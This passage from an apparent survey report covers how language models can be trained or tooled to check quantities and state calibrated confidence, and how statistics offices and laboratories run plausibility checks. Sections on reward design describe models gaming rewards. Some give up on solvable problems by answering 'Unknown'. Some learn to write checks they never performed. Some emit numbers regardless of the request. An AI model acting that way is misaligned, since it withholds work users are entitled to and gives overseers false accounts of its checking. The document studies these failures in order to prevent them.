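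One problem about air flowing over a surface shows why the order matters. It includes a quantity *M*, the square of the air's speed added up over the distance from the surface. A squared speed has units of m²/s², so adding it up over a distance gives m³/s². GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 mini sometimes left out the distance, which makes *M* divided by the square of a speed look like a pure number. It is really a length, so switching from metres to centimetres would change its value by a factor of 100. The later mathematics would run normally but search the wrong set of combinations.

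Cheng and colleagues tested three models on ten problems, each in two wordings, with ten attempts at each wording. GPT-5 mini did all the checking.

| Model assigning the dimensions | Successful at first | Successful after one revision |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 36.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 82.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5 mini | 96.5% | 98.5% |

In one case, GPT-5 mini took η to mean magnetic diffusivity, and the retrieved definitions helped it change this to electrical resistivity. GPT-4o mini had assigned the dimension of time to a temperature difference.

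These gains are much larger than those from most unaided reviews, but here the checker had outside definitions and, for the two older models, was also stronger than the model it checked. The experiment doesn't separate the effects of these two differences.

The check also produced false alarms. In a problem about rough surfaces, all 60 attempts began with the right dimensions, but six failed because of faults in the checker's corrections or the records it cited.

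Like the program that recomputes steps, a dimension check can't distinguish between two quantities of the same kind. The air-flow problem includes three different thicknesses of the layer of slowed air, all in metres, so a model could swap any two and still pass the check.

### Errors that get past each tool

The table shows what each tool would probably do with five errors.

| Error | Review prompt | Recomputing program | Trained scorer | Dimension check with definitions |
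|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7,000 × 60 = 42,000 | May catch it | Catches it | Leaves it to the program | Misses it |
| 3,630 centimetres given as 3,630 metres | May catch it | Catches it | Leaves it to the program | Misses it, since both are lengths |
| *M* without its factor of length | May catch it | Misses it if *M* is on the list of given quantities | Not trained for it | Usually catches it |
| Speed after braking used for speed before | May catch it | Misses it | Often catches it | Misses it |
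| World cement output used for concrete | Rarely catches it | Misses it | Probably misses it | Misses it |

The last error is the false belief behind the low Grand Canyon estimate. Catching it requires a source that shows how much concrete is actually produced, and none of these tools looks up the values in an answer.

The tools also respond differently when a check fails. The system with many verifiers always returns one of its 16 solutions, even if every verifier has rejected all of them, and the user sees an ordinary answer. The dimension checker can block the analysis if a conflict remains after the permitted revisions. Blocking will sometimes hold back a correct analysis, as the rough-surface problem shows, but it prevents confident errors more directly.

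## Training a model to check and to state its doubt

Developers can also train a model to check its work or say how sure it is, whereas prompts and outside tools leave the model unchanged. Most such experiments use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts each question several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the higher-scoring behaviour more likely. The result depends on what the score rewards, and the most common score rewards confident guessing.

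### Why the usual reward favours guessing

Reasoning models typically learn from a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model's best guess at a quantity has a 20% chance of being right, guessing earns 0.2 on average, while "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing therefore earns more on average whenever the guess has any chance of being right, and the reward is the same whether the model states the guess with certainty or with doubt.

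*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proves that under any grading of this kind, some guess has a higher expected score than abstaining. The later journal version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), extends the criticism to benchmarks that count only right answers, because developers compete on them.

Penalising wrong answers changes the incentive. Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, start from a quiz that Kalai and colleagues proposed. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0, and a wrong answer earns −*t*/(1 − *t*), where *t* is a threshold between 0 and 1. If the chance of being right is *p*, answering earns on average

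*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*),

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With *t* at 0.75, a wrong answer costs 3 points. The 20% guess now earns 0.2 − 0.8 × 3 = −2.2, so the model should abstain, but an answer with an 80% chance of being right still earns 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2.

A reward of 1 or 0 can also work if it measures something other than whether the answer is right. In *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (2025), the reward was based on checking the model's output against retrieved evidence. Models trained this way made fewer factual errors and learned not to answer short questions when unsure, presumably because an answer that makes no claims can't contradict the evidence.

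### Rewarding a model for judging its own answers

Training can also reward a model for judging answers instead of producing them. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, February 2026) tested this on three small Qwen2.5 models, using mathematics problems. Each round of judging practice has four steps.

1. The model answers each of 128 problems eight times.
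2. A program compares the answers with the known solutions and labels them right or wrong.
3. The program drops problems that the model got wrong all eight times, then picks 128 answers from a wide range of problems, half of them right and half wrong.
4. The model sees a problem with one of its own answers and says whether the answer is right. It earns the reward if its verdict matches the label.

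Without the even split in step 3, a model that solves 80% of the problems could collect 80% of the rewards by approving everything.

Chen and colleagues compared several ways of combining this with ordinary problem-solving practice. In the alternating schedule, the model practises solving for a set number of steps, then judges the answers it just produced, and repeats. The table gives average problem-solving accuracy across six benchmarks. Every model trained for 1,000 steps in total.

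| Training | 1.5B model | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving only | 20.2% | 28.5% | 38.9% |
| Judging only | 21.7% | 29.5% | 38.4% |
| Both in every step | 21.1% | 28.5% | 37.2% |
| 400 steps of judging, then 600 of solving | 21.6% | 29.1% | 38.7% |
| Alternating | 22.7% | 29.4% | 40.3% |

So practice at judging improved solving. Models trained only to judge solutions solved about as many problems as models trained only to solve them. Alternating between the two tasks beat solving alone by 0.9 to 2.5 points, but for the 3B model it was no better than judging alone. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because two of the six benchmarks are competition exams with few problems.

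Judging improved more clearly, at least in the smallest model. Chen and colleagues had the models judge solutions written by a different model. Judging practice raised the 1.5B model's accuracy from 46% to 62%, the 3B model's from 60% to 66%, and the 7B model's from 64% to 70%. Practice at solving left the 1.5B model at 46% and lowered the 3B model to 55%. Chen and colleagues conclude that learning to solve doesn't teach a model to judge, but their 7B model is an exception, since solving practice alone raised it to 69%.

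The models trained to judge also wrote much shorter solutions. The 7B model used about 1,150 tokens per problem after practice at judging, compared with 4,460 after practice at solving. Chen and colleagues suggest that it had learned when a check was worth making. To test this, they had GPT-4.1 plant mistakes in partial solutions to 1,545 problems, and the model trained to judge recovered from them more often than the others.

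This method has the model practise on its own mistakes, unlike fine-tuning on planted corrections, which transferred poorly to models' own errors. But the model still learns only whether an answer matches the key. A value that is 2% off gets the same label as one that is 1,000 times too high, so the reward doesn't specifically teach the model to notice when an answer is absurdly large or small.

### Rewarding honest confidence

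In July 2025, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, introduced a method that rewards accurate statements of doubt, called RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards). The model gives an answer and a confidence *q* between 0 and 1. If *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)².

The first term rewards being right. The second subtracts the Brier penalty, the squared gap between the confidence and the outcome.

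Suppose an answer has a 60% chance of being right. The table shows what the model earns for different stated confidences.

| Stated confidence | Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.20 |
| 60% | 0.84 | −0.36 | 0.36 |
| 20% | 0.36 | −0.04 | 0.20 |
| 0% | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The truthful 60% earns the most. In general, if the chance of being right is *p*, the average reward works out as

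*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The second part is zero when *q* equals *p* and lowers the reward otherwise, so for any given answer the model earns the most by stating its confidence honestly. The remaining part, *p*², is larger for answers more likely to be right, so the model also has a reason to give its best answer.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions that come with several paragraphs of text. They removed the paragraphs needed to answer some questions, so the model couldn't always know the answer. They tested the model on similar questions and on six other question sets covering trivia, science and mathematics.

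The results use two measures, calibration error and a ranking score (AUROC). Calibration error is the gap between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, measured within groups of answers with similar confidence and then averaged. The ranking score is the chance that a random right answer has a higher stated confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 50% means that stated confidence is no better than chance at ranking right answers above wrong ones.

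| Questions | Training | Accuracy | Calibration error (points) | Ranking score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar to training | None | 39.7% | 53 | 54% |
| | Right answers only | 63.0% | 37 | 50% |
| | RLCR | 62.1% | 3 | 69% |
| Six other sets | None | 53.3% | 40 | 54% |
| | Right answers only | 53.9% | 46 | 50% |
| | RLCR | 56.2% | 21 | 68% |

With the ordinary reward, the model behaved as the guessing argument predicts. On questions like those in training, it was right 63% of the time with a calibration error of 37 points, which is what a model would get by claiming 100% confidence in every answer. RLCR nearly eliminated the error on these questions with almost no loss of accuracy. When Damani and colleagues trained on mathematics instead, the calibration error on mathematics was 10 points with RLCR and 26 with the ordinary reward. On unfamiliar subjects, the stated confidence was still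 off by 21 points on average, so a reader could not rely on it.

### Rewards that teach a model to give up

RLCR depends on the balance between its two terms. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could earn the maximum of zero by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating 0% confidence. Tan and colleagues showed in July 2026 that smaller changes cause the same problem. If the Brier penalty counts double, an honest answer earns on average

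*p* − 2*p*(1 − *p*) = *p*(2*p* − 1),

which is negative whenever *p* is below one half. A model with a 30% chance of being right would earn −0.12 for an honest attempt but 0 for writing "Unknown" with no confidence.

The table shows how this affected Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy. The first two columns cover questions about a text, some with the relevant paragraphs removed, and the last covers the easier problems in a mathematics set.

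| Reward | Easy text questions | Hard text questions | Easier mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers only | 62.7% | 21.0% | 53.1% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 20.3% | 51.1% |
| Brier penalty doubled | 53.0% | 9.6% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% |
| Brier penalty without a reward for being right | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Tan and colleagues count "Unknown" as a wrong answer, but on hard questions many users would prefer it to a guess that is right one time in five. Giving up is harder to defend in mathematics, where the model stopped answering problems that it could have solved about half the time. It solved less than half of the set with the ordinary reward, so if it couldn't tell in advance which problems it would solve, giving up on all of them was the best policy under the doubled penalty.

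Tan and colleagues also worked out which rewards avoid this trap, and their result connects RLCR to the quiz. Stating a confidence of *c* amounts to answering at every threshold *t* below *c* and abstaining at every threshold above it. Adding up the quiz's rewards over all thresholds, each weighted by 2(1 − *t*), gives 1 − (1 − *c*)² for a right answer and −*c*² for a wrong one, which are exactly RLCR's rewards.

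Other weights make the reward harsher or more lenient towards overconfidence. Equal weights give *c* for a right answer and *c* + ln(1 − *c*) for a wrong one. A wrong answer stated with 99% confidence then receives −3.6, compared with −0.98 under RLCR, so this reward suits someone who cares most about confident errors. In experiments with three small models, harsher rewards generally made the models less overconfident. But the equal-weight reward cut accuracy on the easier mathematics problems from 51% with RLCR to 33%, although it did little harm on the other sets.

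### Confidence before and after reasoning

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, June 2026) has a model state its confidence twice, first when it has seen only the question and again after it has reasoned and answered.

Each statement of confidence has its own target. If the model gets six out of eight attempts at a question right, the target for the first confidence is 75% in all eight attempts, because nothing yet distinguishes one attempt from another when the model states it. The target for the second is 100% in the six right attempts and 0% in the two wrong ones. Training rewards right answers and penalizes the squared difference between each confidence and its target.

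Finlay and colleagues compared this with their own runs of RLCR on a 7B and a 30B model, both trained on mathematics. The table gives the calibration error of the final confidence, in percentage points.

| Questions | 7B, RLCR | 7B, CALIBER | 30B, RLCR | 30B, CALIBER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 9.2 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.2 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA) | 14.9 | 9.3 | 13.0 | 2.5 |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 16.1 | 8.2 | 14.4 | 11.1 |
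| Obscure facts (SimpleQA) | 54.6 | 29.6 | 43.7 | 39.9 |

The mathematics figures may make both methods look slightly better than they are, because the researchers used the same questions to choose which version of each model to keep. This doesn't affect the other rows. On obscure facts, the models got only about 5% of the answers right and were still far too confident.

The second confidence differed little from the first. On unfamiliar subjects, the 7B model raised its confidence by an average of 5.0 points when its answer was right and lowered it by 3.6 when its answer was wrong. These changes are in the right direction, but a useful check would lower confidence much more after a wrong answer. The first confidence also predicts only whether the model will succeed, not how large the answer should be, so it can't reveal that a result is 1,000 times too high.

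### When the stated confidence hardly varies

A model can have a low calibration error and still give no useful warning. In one of Finlay and colleagues' comparison runs, the 30B model was right 83% of the time and had a calibration error of 2.3 points, almost as low as CALIBER's, but its ranking score was 51%. It apparently stated about the same confidence for every answer, close to its average accuracy, so a reader could not use that confidence to tell which answers to doubt.

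*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, September 2026) traced this problem to the start of training. Three open-weight models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their answers, even though many of the answers were wrong. Reinforcement learning can reward only the outputs a model produces, so if a model states 40% in one answer out of a thousand, it rarely gets feedback on that value, even when 40% would be exactly right.

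Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR reduced its calibration error but did not improve its ranking score. The few confidence values the model used most had moved closer to its average accuracy. It was 39.1% less accurate on one mathematics benchmark than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

The proposed remedy is to first fine-tune the model on a wide range of confidence values. For each question, the model produces 50 answers. The target confidence for a right answer is halfway between the share of the 50 that are right and 100%, and for a wrong answer it is halfway between that share and 0%. If 30 of the 50 (60%) are right, the targets are 80% and 30%. The training set contains equal numbers of answers for every target value, and the model learns the reasoning only from right answers.

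Wang and colleagues then applied five reinforcement learning methods, with and without this first stage, and found that it improved the calibration error and ranking score of all five. On eight sets of questions outside mathematics, the average calibration error fell from 24–48 points, depending on the method, to 17–19. The remaining error was similar for all five methods, which suggests that a model trained on mathematics learns only partly how reliable it is on other subjects.

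### Training on numerical predictions

All these methods count an answer as either right or wrong. In *From Critic to Confidence* (July 2026), Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues instead based the reward on how far off a number is, which makes their method the closest to training for quantity estimation. They trained two small Qwen3 models to estimate the carbohydrates in a described meal and the prices of household appliances. People with diabetes use carbohydrate estimates to decide how much insulin to take.

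If *d* is the difference between the estimate and the true value, one version of the reward is simply −*d*. The other is proportional to

exp(−*d*² / (2 × 10²)).

An exact estimate earns 1 on this scale, an estimate 7.5 grams off earns 0.75, and one 30 grams off earns 0.01. For comparison, the researchers also trained models with a reward of 1 for carbohydrate estimates within 7.5 grams and 0 for all others, so errors of 8 grams and 800 grams both earned 0.

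The confidence comes from a second network, the critic, which the reinforcement learning method trains alongside the model to predict the reward each answer will earn. Since the reward depends on the size of the error, a low predicted reward means the estimate is probably far off.

| Training | Average carbohydrate error, 4B model | 8B model | Unrelated requests answered with a carbohydrate estimate, 4B model |
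|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1 g | 15.4 g | 33% |
| Fine-tuning on worked examples | 10.2 g | 9.5 g | 73% |
| Reward of 1 or 0 | 14.6 g | 12.4 g | 1% |
| Reward of −*d* | 11.1 g | 11.4 g | 29% |
| Bell-shaped reward | 11.5 g | 10.4 g | 8% |

Rewarding closeness gave better estimates than the reward of 1 or 0. Fine-tuning on worked examples was more accurate still on these meals, but not on meals described in Spanish, Tagalog and three other languages. On those, the 4B model's average error was 30 grams after fine-tuning and 23 to 24 grams with the two graded rewards. The critic was also better at identifying the estimates with the largest errors than the model's stated confidence or token probabilities.

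The last column shows a side effect of the training: how often the models replied with grams of carbohydrate to 500 requests that had nothing to do with food. The −*d* reward deducted 500 points for a response without a number, and Dhaliwal and colleagues suspect that this taught the model to produce a number whatever the request. Such a heavy penalty discourages abstaining, just as a reward of 0 for "I don't know" does.

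For sanity checks, the critic could help set the tolerance, because it predicts the likely error for each question. But Dhaliwal and colleagues tested models with at most 8 billion parameters on two narrow tasks. The reward would need changing for general use, because an error of 10 units matters far more for the number of people in a car than for a country's population. Measuring *d* in orders of magnitude would solve this. With a width of 0.5 instead of 10, an estimate wrong by a factor of three would receive a reward of 0.63, one wrong by a factor of ten 0.14, and one wrong by a factor of 100 almost nothing.

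### Rewards that include physical checks

None of these studies trained a model to judge whether a stated quantity is plausible. A few other studies have included physical checks in the reward, but they did so to improve a model's solutions, equations or programs.

The results for physics problems are discouraging. *Physics-R1* (Yang, 2026) compares two rewards for training an 8-billion-parameter model that reads diagrams. The first gave 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. The second added partial credit for formatting, consistent dimensions, well-formed symbols and respect for conservation laws. The first reward did better on three of four benchmarks, by up to 8.9 points, and equally well on the fourth.

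Yang argues that partial credit does harm because it mostly affects the ranking of wrong answers. The method compares 16 attempts at a problem. If all 16 are wrong, the simple reward gives them the same score and the model learns nothing from them. With partial credit, the wrong answer with the tidiest units scores highest, so the model learns to write tidy units. The experiment doesn't show which of the four kinds of credit caused the harm, and the formatting credit could have caused much of it.

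Lilienthal, Mukherjee and Horawalavithana got a similar result in *Reward Design for Physical Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) with a reward that gave 50% of the weight to the answer and 10% to the correct unit. The rest went mainly to the physical principle and the reasoning. One small model did about as well with this reward as with a simpler one for format and a right answer (17.8% of problems right against 18.3%). The other did worse (4.9% against 8.5%). Under the first reward's weights, a wrong answer with the right unit, principle and format and apparently valid reasoning could earn almost half the full reward.

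Physical checks can instead work as a condition for earning any reward. *SymbolicLM* (2026) trains a model to find equations that fit data, and gives zero reward to any equation with inconsistent dimensions, however well it fits. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Physics* (2026) trains models to write programs that simulate physical systems, and multiplies the reward for accuracy by a factor that shrinks when the output violates the governing equations. In both cases, a wrong result earns no extra reward for passing the physical check. This design seems safer for hard constraints, but it would be a mistake for soft ones because it would penalize a model for reporting something unusual but true.

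### A proposal for training data on plausibility

The table below shows a proposed, untested format for the training data that these studies lack. Each item would contain a claim, whether it is true, the size of any error, and the reason a checker should accept or reject it.

| Claim | Status | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The world produces 4.1 billion kg of cement a year | 1,000 times too low | That is half a kilogram per person |
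| The world produces 4,100 billion kg of cement a year | Sound | About 500 kg per person is surprising, but official statistics support it |
| The world produces 2,000 billion kg of cement a year | Two times too low | A rough estimate can't settle it, so the model should express doubt or look it up |
| An engine running between 600 K and 300 K is 60% efficient | Impossible | The Carnot limit is 50% |
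| A heat pump delivers three units of heat per unit of electricity | Sound | It moves heat from outdoors, so the Carnot limit for engines doesn't apply |

If developers knew the size of each error, they could reward a model for catching large errors without punishing it for missing errors too small for a rough check to expose. The errors should range from a factor of two to a factor of many thousands and include both overestimates and underestimates. Surprising claims should be true about as often as they are false, because otherwise the model could learn to reject whatever sounds odd. The model would learn from the stated reasons what each limit is and where it applies.

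Planted errors alone probably wouldn't be enough, because practice on them has transferred poorly. The data should also include wrong numbers that the model has produced, as in Chen and colleagues' method. Many of the claims should appear inside ordinary tasks, such as a request to summarise a report, because models find far fewer faults when they aren't told to look for them.

The reward could be the negative Brier score of the model's stated probability that a claim is wrong by more than a factor of ten. RLCR's extra reward for correct answers would be necessary when the model judges its own number, because otherwise the model could earn an easy reward by giving a number it knows is wrong and then saying so. The extra reward isn't necessary when the claim comes from someone else, since the model can't change the claim.

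Training on equal numbers of true and false claims helps a model learn to tell them apart, but it also teaches the model to expect half of all claims to be wrong. Suppose a certain kind of claim has a 90% chance of being wrong in the training set, and the model learns to say so. If only 5% of claims in real use are wrong, the odds that such a claim is wrong fall from 9:1 to 9:19, and the right figure is 32%. The last stage of training should therefore use a realistic share of errors.

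### Hedging, needless checks and checks for show

A model trained to state doubt may learn to hedge everything. The extreme case is the models that wrote "Unknown" to avoid a penalty, which can be detected by comparing their accuracy with that of a model trained only on right answers. A milder case is the model that stated about 83% for every answer, which the ranking score detects. Neither measure covers ordinary prose. The calibration studies scored a confidence figure given in a required format, and a model could learn to give a well-calibrated figure there while still sounding certain everywhere else.

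Training can also produce checks that serve no purpose. In *Self-Verifying Reflection Helps Transformers with CoT Reasoning*, tiny models first learned to judge each step of multiplications and Sudoku puzzles, which helped them solve the problems. Further reinforcement learning, with a reward only for the final answer, could make them check more often but did little to make the checks more accurate. A small penalty for each check could discourage this. Re-checking raised Qwen3-8B's accuracy by about 4 percentage points, so for a model like that, a penalty of more than 4% of the reward for a right answer would outweigh the average gain from routine checking. The model would then do better to check only the answers that are more likely to be wrong.

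Rewarding a model for the text of a check will probably teach it to write checks it hasn't done. If a grader gives credit for a sentence such as "this value is physically reasonable", the model will write that sentence whether or not it compared the value with anything. Chen and colleagues avoided this problem by rewarding only the verdict, which a program could compare with a known answer. The same method would work for plausibility, rewarding the model only for accepting sound claims and rejecting false ones.

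## What data validation has learned about plausibility checks

Statistical offices and hospital laboratories have run automatic plausibility checks for about half a century. They handle far more numbers than anyone could look up, and most are right. Their experience shows how often such checks find real errors, how much work false alarms cause, and what can go wrong when software changes a number instead of flagging it.

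### Edit rules in official statistics

Statisticians call a check on survey answers an edit. The United Nations' *Statistical Data Editing* (1994) describes several kinds. A range edit checks one answer, for example by requiring an age between 0 and 120. A consistency edit compares several answers. The areas of a farm's fields, for instance, must add up to the area of the farm. Other edits compare an answer with other respondents' answers or with the same respondent's earlier ones.

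An answer can also be suspicious because it hardly changes. The US Department of Agriculture looks for this in figures on slaughtered hogs. The number of animals may stay about the same from week to week, but their total weight should vary a little. If it doesn't, somebody may have copied the previous week's figure, which a check for extreme values wouldn't catch.

Statisticians use hard edits for some unlikely answers as well as impossible ones. Scotland's census guidance, *Edit and Imputation*, applies them to "highly implausible" answers, with the example of a rule that nobody under 17 can drive to school or work. The guidance notes that some cases may be genuine, since some disabled 16-year-olds may drive in the UK, but the rule removes them all because the vast majority are errors. This is reasonable for a census table, where losing a few teenage drivers changes almost nothing, but it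 would be a mistake if the question were about one particular teenager.

### Deciding which answer to change

A failed consistency edit shows that some answers conflict, but not which one is wrong. In a 1976 paper that the UN volume reprints, Fellegi and Holt proposed making the record consistent by changing as few answers as possible. This keeps the most original data. It is also likely to identify the real mistake if errors are rare, because one wrong answer is then more likely than two.

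Suppose a census record lists an eight-year-old as married and as the spouse of the head of the household. The census office has two rules: anyone under 15 must be single, and the spouse of the head must be married.

1. The software checks the record against both rules. It breaks only the first, which involves age and marital status.
2. Changing the marital status to "single" would satisfy the first rule but break the second. To avoid such dead ends, the software combines the two rules into a third: the spouse of the head must be at least 15.
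3. The record breaks the first and third rules. Age is the only answer that appears in both, so changing it is enough.
4. The software replaces the age with that of a similar person whose record passed every check.

Fellegi and Holt saw the last step as a fallback. They preferred to ask the respondent again, to "avoid 'manufacturing' data instead of collecting it".

The method goes wrong when errors come in groups. If the record really belongs to an eight-year-old and somebody copied two of the mother's answers onto it, the software will change the one answer that was right.

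A Spanish simulation in the UN volume shows how much the method depends on overlap between questions. The researchers planted random errors in survey records and used software based on Fellegi and Holt's method to correct them. One variable, closely tied to other answers, had 6,504 errors. The software made 6,495 changes to it, and the data clearly improved. Another variable, tied to only one or two others, had 6,620 errors. The software made 1,832 changes to it, and the data didn't improve. The researchers explain that with so few related answers, the software may change either the wrong answer or a correct one.

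Human editors often make corrections that the rule of changing the fewest answers would not choose. *A generalized Fellegi-Holt paradigm for automatic error localization* therefore proposes counting correction steps instead of changed answers. For example, if someone entered two amounts in each other's boxes, swapping them back could count as one step even though it changes two answers.

### Over-editing and selective editing

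Every added rule flags more records, which a reviewer must then check or software changes automatically. Statisticians call it over-editing when this effort no longer improves the results enough to justify it. Over-editing can also damage data. If software "corrects" every unusual but genuine answer, the published figures will make the world look more regular than it is.

One response is to start from the totals. Leopold Granquist of Statistics Sweden, whose work the UN volume covers at length, looks for inconsistencies in the aggregate figures and traces them back to individual records. This avoids corrections that would not affect the published result. The volume reports significant savings in some cases.

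Selective editing applies the same idea to each record by giving it a score. A common version is

score = *w* × |*y* − *e*| / *T*,

where *y* is the reported value, *e* is the expected value, *w* is the number of units in the population that the respondent represents, and *T* is the estimated total. Reviewers look at the highest scores and leave the rest alone.

Suppose a survey estimates total employment at 2 million. A small firm that represents 20 firms like it reports 50 employees, up from 5 the year before. Its score is 20 × 45 / 2,000,000, or 0.045%. A large firm that represents only itself reports 52,000 employees, up from 48,000, and its score is 4,000 / 2,000,000, or 0.2%. The reviewer should call the large firm first, even though its figure rose by only 8% and the small firm's rose tenfold.

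The score can miss errors that many firms share. If thousands of firms misread a question in the same way, each may score too low for review even though their combined errors distort the total.

### Comparing patients with their own last result

Hospital laboratories compare a patient's result with the same patient's previous one, which they call a delta check. Castro-Castro and Sánchez-Navarro (2021), in *Estimation of change limits (deltacheck) in clinical laboratory*, calculated the change as

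*D* = (current result − previous result) / previous result × 100%.

Their limits for potassium are −19% and +22%. If a patient's potassium rises from 3.6 to 4.6 millimoles per litre, *D* is 28%, so the check flags the result even though both values are normal. The second tube may contain another patient's blood, or fluid from a drip may have contaminated it.

The researchers used a year of hospital results to set limits for each test, so that the check would flag the 5% largest falls and the 5% largest rises. They chose 5% partly based on how many staff were available to review the flagged results.

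In a test on 43 laboratory reports known to be wrong, the potassium limit check caught 27 of the 42 that included potassium, while the platelet check caught only 6 of 42. Checks on potassium, albumin, creatinine, glucose and haemoglobin together caught all 43.

That perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the laboratory's staff had found these errors by looking for implausible results, so the test excluded errors that looked ordinary. Combining checks also adds false alarms. Five independent checks that each flag 10% of results would together flag 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%, of reports. The real share is probably lower because the five tests are related, but the study doesn't report it.

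In *How useful are delta checks in the 21st century?*, Ovens and Naugler (2012) avoided the first problem by creating the errors themselves. They took about 8,000 pairs of results from hospital patients in Calgary and swapped some of the second results between patients. Most of the checks they tested caught fewer than 20% of these mix-ups. The best one, based on creatinine, caught 83% but also flagged half of the correct results.

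They estimate that if one sample in 1,000 is mixed up, 12% of the "best" check's alerts would be real mix-ups. That figure combines the highest hit rate of one check with the lowest false alarm rate of another, and no single check has both. Calculated from each check's own two rates, the share is at most about 1.2%.

Machine learning does better. *Analyte Importance Analysis in Machine Learning-Based Detection of Wrong-Blood-in-Tube Errors* (Sürmeli, Staritzbichler and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained on changes in up to nine blood-count measurements at once. With six or more measurements and a threshold that catches 80% of simulated mix-ups, 16% to 19% of alerts would be real, assuming five mix-ups per 1,000 samples. The table recalculates these percentages for one mix-up per 1,000 samples so that the studies are comparable.

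| Check | Simulated mix-ups caught | Alerts that are real mix-ups, at 1 per 1,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, change per day | 83% | 0.2% |
| Creatinine, change of more than 50% | 26% | 1.2% |
| Potassium, change of more than 20% | 19% | 0.3% |
| Machine learning, six or more measurements | 80% | about 4% |

At that rate, even the machine-learning models would raise about 24 false alarms for every mix-up they caught. Sürmeli and colleagues warn that too many false alarms could lead staff to ignore correct alarms.

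Schifman, Talbert and Souers (2017), in *Delta check practices and outcomes*, followed up 4,505 cases from 49 laboratories in which a delta check had raised at least one alert. Only 12 were mislabelled samples, and 234 (about 5%) had any problem with the sample or the test, including contamination and clotting. The laboratories reported 56% of the results without change or comment. Cases with several alerts were more likely to reveal a problem, which supports combining checks.

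Many of the other alerts reflected real changes in the patient, sometimes because of treatment. A surprising result can also be the most urgent one. Croatia's *National recommendations of the Working Group for Post-analytics* therefore say that software should never approve a critical value. A person should check it and report it to the doctor immediately.

### Means that no set of whole numbers can produce

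The GRIM test (Granularity-Related Inconsistency of Means) finds errors in published averages using only arithmetic. Brown and Heathers (2016), in *The GRIM test*, explain it with an invented study in which 28 people rate from 1 to 7 how strongly they believe that pigs can fly. The reported mean is 5.19.

Every rating is a whole number, so the total must be one too. Multiplying 5.19 by 28 gives 145.32, so the nearest possible totals are 145 and 146:

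145 / 28 = 5.179, which rounds to 5.18

146 / 28 = 5.214, which rounds to 5.21

No total gives a mean of 5.19, so that mean is impossible. The check requires no knowledge of psychology and no estimate of what the mean should be.

Its hit rate depends on the number of people, *N*. With two decimal places there are 100 possible endings, and only about *N* of them can occur. A mean that is wrong at random therefore fails with a probability of about

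1 − *N*/100.

The check has a 72% chance of catching a wrong mean from 28 people, a 25% chance for 75 people, and no chance for 100 or more. If an article contains several wrong means, the check is more likely to catch at least one. If six are wrong and each comes from 75 people, the chance that all six pass is 0.75⁶, or 18%.

Brown and Heathers looked at 260 psychology articles and could apply the test to 71, of which 36 contained at least one mean that appeared impossible. They asked for the data behind the 21 articles with the more serious problems and got data or an explanation for nine. All nine had reporting errors, and in eight the test had found a genuine inconsistency. Brown and Heathers didn't request data for the 15 articles with minor problems, so these results don't show how reliable the test was on those articles.

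In at least six of the nine cases, a wrong or unclear sample size explained some or all of the impossible means. Like a failed consistency edit, the test shows that two numbers conflict but not which one is wrong.

In the ninth case, the test raised a false alarm because each person's score was the average of several ratings. In the pig study, for example, if each of the 28 people had answered three questions, there would be 84 ratings, and a mean of 5.19 would be possible because 436 / 84 is 5.190. *Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience* (2026) describes a published dispute over this mistake. It also warns against using the test on ages, which researchers may record in fractions of a year, and on numbers with a missing final zero. With 16 people, a mean can round to 3.4 but not to 3.40.

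### Schemas and the dark matter repository

In machine-learning pipelines, engineers often write plausibility rules into a schema, which lists every field in the data with its type, unit and permitted values. Software checks new data against the schema before a model uses it. Suppose a schema allows body weights from 2 to 300 kilograms. If a hospital starts sending weights in grams, a 70-kilogram adult appears as 70,000 and fails the check, but if it sends pounds, the same adult appears as 154 and passes. Comparing the new average with earlier ones would catch the switch to pounds, because the average would more than double.

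Yuan and Ramanathan (2026), in *Towards LLM-Powered Automation of a Dark Matter Constraint Repository*, used similar rules to check a language model's readings of scientific graphs. They wanted to help maintain AxionLimits, a repository of over 600 experimental limits on how strongly hypothetical particles can interact with ordinary matter. One volunteer does most of the maintenance. Papers usually publish a limit as a curve in a graph, but some graphs show the interaction strength *g*, while others show *g*² or a particle lifetime.

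In the fixed pipeline, the model reads the curve exactly as plotted and labels the quantity it shows. Ordinary code then converts the values. Suppose a graph shows *g*² at 10⁻²⁴, so *g* is 10⁻¹². If the model takes the square root itself and reports 10⁻¹² but still labels the quantity as *g*², the code will take the root again and return 10⁻⁶, which is a million times too high.

To prevent this, the code first checks whether the values fit the declared quantity. For the very weak interactions in the repository, 10⁻¹² is far too large to be *g*², so the code treats the declaration as wrong and doesn't take the square root. With Claude Opus 4.8 as the model, this check kept one reading within 0.06 orders of magnitude, or about 15%, of the repository's curve. Without it, the reading would have been off by six orders of magnitude.

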